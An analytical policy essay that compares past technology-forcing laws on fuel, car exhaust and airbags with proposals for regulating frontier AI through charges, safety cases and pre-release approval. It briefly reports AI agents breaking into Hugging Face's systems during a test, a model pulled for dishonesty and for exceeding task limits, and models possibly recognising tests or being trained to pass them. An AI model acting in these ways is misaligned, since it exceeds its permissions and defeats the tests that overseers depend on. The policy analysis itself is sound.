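The fuel programme also set a demanding target without the usual option of buying waiver credits. Congress had set no cellulosic targets after 2022, so in July 2023 EPA set that year's target itself, at 840 million gallons. Because EPA had not used its power to cut the target, it had no waiver credits to sell.

In December 2023, the refiners' trade group, AFPM, asked for a partial waiver. It estimated that production would be 81 million gallons short, and later raised that to 123 million by including the previous year's deficits. Fuel credits were selling for about $3 each, with no waiver credits to cap the price. AFPM said the shortfall would cost refiners $237 million.

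EPA's *Denial of AFPM Petition for Partial Waiver of 2023 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard* (2024) accepted that production had fallen short but not that refiners were unable to comply. EPA estimated that refiners needed about 850 million fuel credits. Producers had generated 775 million for 2023, and refiners could use another 75 million left over from 2022, which was roughly enough to cover the shortfall. Sixteen companies also owed about 25 million credits from 2022, but some were disputing their obligations in court.

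A refiner that still couldn't find enough credits could carry its deficit into 2024. The law allows this for one year only, so a company that had already carried a deficit into 2023 had to clear it. Supply had also fallen short in 2017, by about 5 million of the 290 million credits required. Refiners carried forward a deficit of about 20 million that year, and EPA saw no noticeable disruption, although waiver credits were also available then. EPA calculated that the $237 million would raise wholesale fuel costs by only about 0.05%.

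The denial also contains one of the clearest official arguments against easy waivers. If EPA reduced a target whenever production fell short, refiners might put off buying fuel in the hope of another reduction. Producers would then lose sales, some might close, and investors would be less willing to fund new plants, so the next year's shortfall could be larger. EPA offered no measurement of this effect, and it was considering a case in which it thought companies could comply anyway. Its argument is therefore of little help in deciding what a regulator should do when compliance is impossible.

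### EPA's change of policy

EPA has since reduced the target twice, both times after the year in question had ended.

| Year | Original target (billion gallons) | Supply that EPA counted | EPA's response | Waiver credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 0.63 | Cut the target to match supply | On sale |
| 2023 | 0.84 | 0.775, plus 0.075 in saved credits | Refused a waiver | None |
| 2024 | 1.09 | 1.01 | Cut the target to match supply | On sale |
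| 2025 | 1.38 | 1.21 | Cut the target to match supply | On sale at $1.91 |

EPA first proposed to reduce the 2024 target under a general waiver power, which does not require it to sell waiver credits. After public comments, it switched to the power specific to cellulosic fuel, which does. In the final rule of July 2025, EPA interpreted that power as requiring it to reduce the target whenever projected production is below it. It acknowledged that it had not done so for 2023. It estimated that the 2024 reduction would save $187 million.

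EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), a rule from April 2026, makes the latest reduction and also sets targets for 2026 and 2027. EPA intends to count the available supply in the same way in future years. A refiner can therefore expect relief if the whole industry falls short, the expectation EPA warned about in 2024. But a refiner that hasn't bought enough fuel must still pay for waiver credits or carry a deficit.

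The targets are also now set on a less ambitious basis. Congress chose the 2022 figure fifteen years ahead, hoping that innovation would catch up. EPA bases its own targets on what it projects companies will produce and use, and the courts have told it to aim for accuracy when it cuts a target to match supply. The duty now mostly makes refiners buy what producers can already supply.

Both renewable fuel producers and refiners have contested EPA's decisions. The RNG Coalition's *Petition for Reconsideration Regarding Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025) asked EPA to reconsider the 2024 waiver. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' *Petition for Review* (2026) asks a federal appeal court to review the April 2026 rule. Pillard notes that her court had already resolved challenges to the targets for every year from 2010 to 2019, in which producers argued that EPA had cut too much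 and refiners that it had cut too little. A legislature that lets an AI regulator adjust an ambitious target should probably expect similar challenges from both sides.

### What an AI regulator could charge for

AI safety differs from these examples because frontier developers lack a test to measure the shortfall. When carmakers lacked a device that would pass the emissions test, EPA could still prescribe the test and measure a car's failure in grams per mile. A regulator can't charge a developer for being 30% less safe than the law requires if nobody can measure how safe the model is.

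The law could instead charge for something narrower that can be measured. In the example from the first section, the law allows a model to answer one in a thousand dangerous requests about pathogens, and the model answers five. If each extra answer per thousand cost $10 million, the developer would owe $40 million. But the measured failure rate depends on the format of the test, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* found. A format that raised the rate by five percentage points would add 50 failures per thousand, and $500 million to the bill. Developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the format and to train their models on whatever resembled the test.

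Counting gallons of fuel is far easier than measuring a shortfall in AI safety, yet companies still dispute the count. AFPM put the 2023 shortfall at 123 million credits, while EPA thought there might be little or no shortfall. For 2025, EPA had to exclude about 75 million credits for fuel not used for transport.

A law could also charge developers for missing evidence. It could require the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit assurance, which is not yet feasible, and charge a developer for each level it falls short, perhaps as a share of its revenue. The regulator would only have to decide which level of evidence the developer had reached, not measure the danger itself. The charge would serve the purpose of technology-forcing law by rewarding research into better audits. The weakness is that the levels describe how far an outsider can trust the evidence, not how safe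 the model is, so a developer could avoid the charge by giving excellent evidence about a dangerous model.

A regulator could also charge developers for each harmful incident. Such a charge is easy to understand, but it gives developers a reason not to find or report incidents. Counting incidents would also give the regulator no information about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### Gradual harm and catastrophic harm

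Even with a perfect unit for measuring the shortfall, charging for it would suit some dangers better than others. Air pollution builds up from millions of small sources. If one company's engines are slightly dirtier than the limit and another's are slightly cleaner, the air is about the same, so the regulator can let the first company pay while it catches up. Some harms from AI are similar, such as wrong answers to ordinary medical questions, which are frequent enough to count and usually affect one person each. A regulator could estimate the average harm and charge accordingly, and a developer that improved its model would pay less.

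One developer's very safe model does not offset the catastrophic risk from another developer's dangerous one. The regulator would also have to guess how much to charge. Suppose it believes that a model has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, which a large developer could easily pay. If the real chance is one in 1,000, the charge should have been $1 billion. Nobody can run enough tests to tell these two cases apart, and the regulator might discover that the charge was too low only when the disaster happened.

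A charge has one advantage over liability for such harms, because a developer has to pay it every year, while still solvent. This could make the developer search harder for a method. But the model stays in use in the meantime, and the payment protects no one from it unless the government spends the money on safeguards.

One possible compromise follows the rule for heavy engines, which lets a manufacturer pay for a moderate failure but not a severe one. An AI law could charge developers for excess errors in familiar uses, where tests can bound the failure rate, but sell no exemption for models that might help kill thousands of people. The regulator would then have to decide which models belong in that group, and whether developers may release models they cannot show to be outside it.

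## The case for forbidding release until safety is shown

A shortfall charge lets a dangerous model stay in use as long as the developer pays. For the most capable models, supporters of the strictest view instead want the law to forbid release until the developer has shown that its model is safe enough. They see the lack of an accepted method for showing this as a reason to wait. They think the developer should bear the burden of the uncertainty because it chose to build the model and knows most about it.

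American state laws place this burden differently. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, provided it has followed its published framework and has not misled anyone about the risk. An approval law would require an independent body to accept the developer's evidence of safety before release. Supporters often propose starting with only the largest developers and requiring stronger evidence as models become more capable. They admit that nobody yet knows how to establish safety with high confidence, but they argue that regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power also set demanding standards before the science was mature, and that companies then paid for the research because they couldn't sell their products without it.

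Uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting. Suppose a model would bring the public $20 billion of benefits a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A regulator thinks the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be one in ten or practically zero. The average chance is 5%, so the expected loss is $50 billion a year, and it's better to wait while research might show which figure is right. But if the worse figure is one in a hundred, the expected loss is only $5 billion a year, and the same reasoning favours release.

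The strict view therefore depends on the danger being large as well as uncertain. Its supporters can cite industry leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But his estimate covers the whole future of AI, and the chance that any one release causes a disaster could be far lower.

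OpenAI has accepted part of this view for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The requirement would apply earlier than a ban on release, which does nothing about harm during training and testing. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

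### What a safety case contains

Safety cases became common because regulators lost confidence in fixed design rules. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show safety by following such rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave companies little reason to examine whether a system as a whole was safe. In a safety case, the company must argue that the risk from its system is acceptable, and the starting assumption is that the risk is unacceptable.

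A safety case has to state what the developer claims, why the claim follows, what evidence supports it and under what conditions it holds. A very short one for the pathogen example might look like this:

- Claim: for the next year, access to this model will not enable an amateur to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- Argument: production takes five difficult steps, an amateur needs help with all of them, and the model can't give useful help with two.
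- Evidence: outside biologists tested the model on each step, and none of 40 amateurs who used it completed a harmless version of the task.
- Conditions of use: customers reach the model only through the developer's own service, and the developer must write a new case if it adds laboratory tools or trains the model much further.

Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, because it relies on the model being too weak to cause the harm. The argument fails once a model can help with all five steps. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards will stop misuse or, if the worry is about what the model does on its own, that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for such systems.

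A regulator can find faults in this case even without a fixed test to apply. If 7% of amateurs could succeed with the model's help, a trial of 40 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes, yet 70 people might succeed if a thousand tried. The regulator could therefore find the trial insufficient and examine the two steps at which the model supposedly fails. It could hire its own biologists to attempt them, or ask whether an amateur could pay a commercial laboratory to do them instead. It could also check whether the developer would notice a customer connecting the model to laboratory equipment. It could then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it only for verified researchers.

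A safety case is harder to pass than the Illinois audit, in which the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. For a safety case, the developer must also explain why following that framework makes the model safe enough. A company that promised only to have senior staff consider the test results would have almost no argument that its model is safe enough.

Some engineers say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent".

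OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines mostly list precautions that a case should cover. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train) to find gaps, and keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

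Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. All of them work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas under an approval law an outsider would hold the veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

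### Can anyone judge compliance?

Critics object that a duty to show safety is arbitrary if nobody can say what evidence would be enough. One reviewer might accept the 40-person trial and another might demand 4,000 people, so approval would depend on which reviewer the developer got.

A US appeals court considered a similar complaint in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972). A federal agency had ordered carmakers to protect people in a frontal crash even if they weren't wearing seat belts, which in practice meant fitting airbags. The carmakers argued that airbags weren't ready and that the agency could not require technology that nobody had fully developed. The court held that the agency could set standards that forced companies to develop new technology.

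But the carmakers won their challenge to the test. The law required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", but the agency had too loosely described the crash-test dummy on which carmakers had to measure forces. For example, the rules did not adequately specify how flexible its neck should be. Two dummies that fit the description could give different readings in the same crash, so a car might pass with one and fail with the other. The court suspended the requirement until the agency had specified a better dummy and given the companies reasonable time to use it. The agency issued a detailed specification in 1973.

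An AI regulator under a law with the same wording would probably lose a similar case. It could demand a safeguard that nobody had built, but it couldn't enforce the demand through a reviewer's opinion of a safety case. However, the decision interpreted one statute, and Congress could leave the word "objective" out of an AI law. An approval law would also work differently from American car regulation. Carmakers certify their own cars and the government checks them afterwards, so they need to be able to run the government's test themselves. Under an approval law, the developer gets an answer before release. The answer may be wrong or inconsistent, but the developer doesn't risk a penalty years later for misjudging a vague standard.

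California's legislature faced the same problem with SB 1047, a bill Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Earlier versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. In August 2024, the bill's sponsors changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care". This shifted the test from the strength of the evidence that a model was safe to the developer's conduct, so a developer could comply without being able to show that its model was safe.

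Wiener defended the new wording as a familiar standard based on centuries of common law, and said the bill required large companies only to do the safety testing they had already promised. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and wanted federal rules instead. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, objected that the bill relied on official guidance that did not yet exist.

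Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. His veto is therefore weak evidence of whether "reasonable care" would have worked. The final bill still forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require anyone else's approval, so developers would have made the first judgement themselves.

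### How aviation approves designs its rules do not cover

Aviation regulators have a procedure for approving designs that their existing rules don't cover. If an aircraft has a novel feature, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for it, which must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which sets out the tests, analyses and inspections it will use, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. The regulator and the company can therefore settle how to judge a new design without waiting for an industry-wide standard.

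The Boeing 787 shows that even a careful regulator can accept a badly wrong safety analysis. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, because its rules dealt with older types. Boeing's safety assessment predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody had died, and the FAA was able to ground the aircraft until Boeing redesigned the battery system. An AI regulator could order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) people had already downloaded.

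In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its guidance on machine learning, covering systems that assist or work alongside people. It calls for developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. The FAA's roadmap, published the same year, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. Industry engineers in Europe and America have also been drafting a joint standard.

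This work supports the strict view for narrow systems. A developer can describe the lighting, weather and types of runway that a runway-detection camera will encounter and collect examples of them, but nobody can list everything that millions of people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Aviation also has a level of safety that a new feature must match. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A frontier AI regulator would have to set its own level before it could require developers to meet it.

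Special conditions answer the complaint that a regulator can't act without a fixed test, but they don't solve the scientific problem that Stanovsky and colleagues raise. A regulator and a developer can still agree on a means of compliance that reveals little about untested cases. An AI regulator using this approach would probably approve narrow uses fairly often and refuse wide public release of the most capable models. Strict supporters would accept that result, while developers would see it as close to a ban.

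### When the evaluator is late

An approval law also needs a rule for when the reviewer runs out of time or can't reach a conclusion. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

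In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement is weakest when the evaluator is busiest. She suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. She accepts that OpenAI's design has one real advantage, since no single official can censor a release, but she argues that disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards can't undo a catastrophe.

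The deadline rule matters a great deal if the evaluator is short of staff. Suppose developers submit ten models a year and CAISI can evaluate only six, one at a time. Under OpenAI's rule, about four of the ten would reach the public without a completed evaluation. A strict approval rule would prevent this, but after two years eight models would be waiting, and the last would wait about fourteen more months for its evaluation to begin. A two-month extension would help with an occasional delay but not a permanent shortage, since CAISI would still finish only six evaluations a year.

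Money alone may not fix this. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but she thinks the main limits are the cost of hiring experts whom AI companies also want and the cost of setting up classified computing facilities. She suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

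Senate negotiators took a stricter approach in September 2026, aiming to let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would also owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, but it was unclear what would count as "reasonable". A judge reviewing a blocked release might therefore have no agreed test for deciding whether the government was right, as in the Chrysler case.

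| Proposal | If the evaluation is late | If the evaluator finds the model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | The developer may release the model | The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response |
| Khan's suggested change | The evaluator gets a limited extension | As in the blueprint |
| Senate draft | Not settled | The government could block the release, and the company could go to court |
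| Strict approval law | No release until the evaluation ends | No release |

Anthropic's position is between these. Khan reports that its June framework would let the government block or reverse a release. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's later draft bill would require a federal judge's order.

The Senate draft has not become a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that the committee could not consider a bill before the November elections and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump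 had also suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, with at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But in early December AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers had not even agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules.

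OpenAI's position has changed since June. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). If these gates work like the evaluation in the June blueprint, the developer would still make the final decision on release.

### Competitors who do not wait

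A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may end up using the less careful company's model. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the model it was building. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

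Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Its other reasons were that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve without help from the rest of the industry.

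These are reasons for a company not to make the promise alone, and supporters of an approval law think they strengthen the case for such a law. If every developer has to wait for approval, a careful developer loses much less by waiting. OpenAI now makes a similar argument for shared standards. It paused training of its most capable models in the autumn, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to a report by the Greek trade outlet InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

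OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability, but the proposal does not say who would enforce this or what role governments would have. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers commit to not crossing common limits until their ability to monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). This is close to the strict view, except that the companies would bind themselves.

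Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A law based on such limits would therefore need accepted methods for deciding both when the duty begins and whether a developer has met it.

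Companies have sometimes waited without a law requiring it. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within the limits of a task. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. But waiting is easier for a company that is ahead, and one in second place might not make the same choice. Zvi argued that Anthropic was able to hold back its next large models because the one it had just released was stronger than its competitors'.

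An approval law could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. Khan compares pre-release audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete at the frontier. A law that covered only companies spending billions on AI would spare most start-ups the cost, but it might also let a small company release a dangerous model without review.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Congress could require approval for any model offered to American customers, wherever it was trained, so a Chinese developer would gain no advantage in the American market. The law would not stop that developer from selling elsewhere, or a foreign government from using a model that American reviewers had rejected. OpenAI said in September that compatible international standards would be necessary, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national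 AI safety rules*. Without them, how much of its lead an American company lost would depend heavily on how long it had to wait. A six-week review would probably use up little of that lead, but a ban that lasted until someone invented an accepted method could use up all of it.

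## Does a binding duty bring the missing method into being?

People who want to charge developers for a safety shortfall, or to forbid release until they show safety, expect companies to invent the missing method once the law makes it necessary. Congress has twice acted on a similar expectation about environmental technology. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90%, and within six years a car had met limits that the industry called impossible. In 2007 it ordered fuel companies to use rising volumes of cellulosic biofuel, but nobody produced any during the first two years of that requirement.

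### How carmakers came to fit catalytic converters

Carmakers met the 1970 limits late, and one of them at first only in a weaker form. EPA suspended the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for a year in April 1973, and the limit on nitrogen oxides that July. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974. In early 1975 EPA allowed another year because converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, though this danger never materialised. Congress revised the timetable in 1977.

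| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Limit in the 1977 law | Model year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

These final dates come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, dates the carbon monoxide limit a year later. In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides, starting in 1994. This returned the limit to the original 0.4 grams, eighteen years after the date first set for it.

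In the meantime carmakers had to meet interim limits, which EPA set to push them towards catalytic converters. An oxidation converter turns the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in hot exhaust into harmless gases. According to Dexter, General Motors fitted one to every 1975 car, Chrysler to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third.

Controlling nitrogen oxides required a better device, the three-way converter. It removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine keeps the mixture close to 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel, so the car also needs an oxygen sensor and electronic control. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called this "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that four test Volvos had met all three of the original limits, even after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. They emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8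 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, and they used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states. Critics replied that California's test was easier than EPA's, that the sensor lasted only 15,000 miles and that the system might not suit larger engines. But by 1978 General Motors planned to put three-way converters on all its 1981 cars.

By 1970 other industries already used converters, for example on mining machinery, and in 1957 a research group set up by the carmakers had called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. The duty mainly made companies turn a known device into one that was durable and cheap enough for ordinary cars. This still took a lot of work, and EPA later estimated that the 90% cuts added $746 to the cost of a car.

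A 1963 California law had already meant that carmakers could not delay exhaust controls simply by failing to develop them. The state could require controls within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed, whoever made them. In March 1964 the carmakers said that 1967 models were the earliest they could manage. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from independent firms. By August the carmakers had decided that they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. The EU's abandoned trigger for the AI Act also depended on outsiders' progress, but those outsiders were standards committees and officials with no product to sell.

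The changing limits also caused some waste. Chrysler developed a "lean-burn" engine that controlled hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter, but the engine could not meet the tighter nitrogen oxide limits by itself. Chrysler cut the number of lean-burn cars it planned for 1976 from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations more than technical problems. A company can therefore invest in a method and lose because the law later requires something else.

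### What patents and airbags add

Patent applications are a rough measure of when companies worked hardest. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) counted 2,098 successful American patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again in the 1990s, when governments tightened emission limits.

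The statistical evidence that regulation caused this pattern is weaker than the pattern suggests. In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment, which did not predict emission patents. They think the quiet 1980s obscured the effect, and rely instead on differences between years. The 1970s and 1990s had more emission patents than the general trend in car patents explains, and the excess peaked one to three years before new limits took effect. This timing fits an industry that designs its models years ahead. But differences between years also reflect anything else that changed, such as fuel prices.

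Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies faced a similar duty at the same time. In 1970 the federal safety agency, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973. General Motors fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for testing and offered them as an option on some 1974 models, but it had sold only about 10,000 cars with them by 1976 and then dropped the option. Ford chose an alternative that NHTSA had accepted, a system that kept the car from starting until people buckled their seat belts. Chrysler did not make airbags standard on its domestic cars until 1988.

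In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that how regulators implement such a duty greatly affects the result. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the argument as saying that carmakers took EPA more seriously than NHTSA because EPA needed Congress to postpone its deadlines, while NHTSA could postpone its own. This is broadly right, although EPA could grant one-year suspensions itself. Lee and colleagues object that the explanation ignores how complex the two technologies were and how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers.

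Neither explanation includes the inadequate crash-test dummy that led the court in *Chrysler* to suspend the requirement. The dummy was probably only one cause of the delay, which lasted until the late 1980s. Still, AI regulators should find it worrying that a measurement problem could hold up a duty when a working safety device already existed.

### Cellulosic fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress set targets for cellulosic fuel, which no plant was then making on a commercial scale. EPA cut each year's target to the output it projected, but even those projections proved far too high.

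| Year | Volume in the 2007 law (million gallons) | EPA's projection (million gallons) | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | None |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | None |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.65 | About 22,000 gallons |

For 2012, EPA projected output of 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons, the unit used in the law (Williams, 2013, in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*). Oil & Gas Journal (2014), a trade publication that opposed the programme, puts that year's output at 21,810 gallons, or about one gallon for every 23,000 that Congress had asked for. Output rose to 690,539 gallons in the first eleven months of 2013, when the law called for a billion.

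The duty did not clearly increase research either. *Mandates and the Incentives for Innovation* (Clancy and Moschini, 2014) reports that Karmarker-Deshmukh and Pray found no significant link between the renewable fuel law and biofuel patents. Oil prices and government grants predicted patents in some versions of the analysis. The study had only about 28 years of data, though, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

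Supply later grew to more than a billion gallons a year, but most of it was vehicle fuel made from biogas rather than fuel from the plants Congress had imagined. Biogas is mostly methane, and operators collect it from landfills, sewage works and farm waste. EPA began to count biogas fuel as cellulosic in July 2014, and this fuel soon accounted for nearly all the cellulosic credits.

If Congress mainly wanted to replace fossil fuel, biogas is a partial success. Lorries and buses run on it, and some of the methane might otherwise have escaped. But landfill operators had collected gas for decades, and some already used it to generate electricity. The programme gave an existing technique a new market and did little to produce the cheap liquid fuel from grass and crop waste that Congress had hoped for.

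An AI regulator with an unmet target could similarly widen the definition of acceptable evidence until an existing benchmark qualified. This would be worse than what happened with fuel, because a lorry that burns biogas uses less diesel however the gas is classified. Accepting a benchmark that is a poor guide to a model's behaviour would protect nobody.

### Fining the customers of an unsuccessful inventor

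Refiners had to buy cellulosic fuel according to EPA's forecast, so an optimistic forecast cost them money. Their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, complained that they had to pay for "phantom gallons" (Nason 2013, *D.C. Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets*). The association sued over the 2012 forecast and won that part of its case in January 2013.

EPA had admitted that it was trying both to predict production and to balance the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". It reasoned that a higher requirement would create a larger market and so encourage companies to build plants.

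The court held that the forecast had to "take neutral aim at accuracy". If production is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 10 million gallons, a forecast of 6 million is neutral because the possible overestimate and underestimate are equal. A forecast of 9 million would be too high in two of the three cases, by 7 or 3 million, and too low by only 1 million in the third. Williams objected to deliberately choosing a method that favours overestimates in this way.

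His reasons came mostly from the statute. "Projected volume" ordinarily means a prediction of what will happen, and Congress told EPA to base it on an estimate by the government's energy statisticians. Congress had made the reduction compulsory to protect refiners from having to buy more fuel than anyone produced. EPA pointed out that a refiner could carry a shortfall into the next year, but a refiner that did so in 2010 would have found no fuel in 2011 either. The court did let EPA use the producers' plans as evidence, since almost nobody else had the information.

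EPA also argued that courts had approved technology-forcing standards before. In a case about diesel engines, a regulator only had to identify the main steps needed to develop a device and give plausible reasons to think that the industry could complete them in time. Williams distinguished those cases from EPA's policy, which he summed up as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The refiners were "captive consumers" of fuel that other companies had to invent, whereas the diesel rule put pressure on companies with the expertise to work on the solution.

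The same judgment let EPA keep its wider target for advanced biofuels. Producers already knew how to make biodiesel and sugarcane ethanol, and the court thought low estimates of supply mostly reflected a lack of buyers, which continued pressure on refiners would tend to fix. A duty to buy can therefore increase the supply of something that already exists, even if it does little for something nobody can make yet.

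The distinction between buyers and inventors is less clear for the converter. Chemical companies and other suppliers, not the carmakers on whom the duty fell, developed much of the core technology. *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) likewise finds that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers later gradually took the lead. The duty still worked. Carmakers could order a catalyst to their own specification, test it on their engines and redesign the rest of the car around it. Ford, for example, contracted for the catalyst maker Engelhard to supply up to 60% of its converters for 1975 to 1977. A refiner could in principle have invested in a cellulosic plant, but it had far less influence over whether the process would work.

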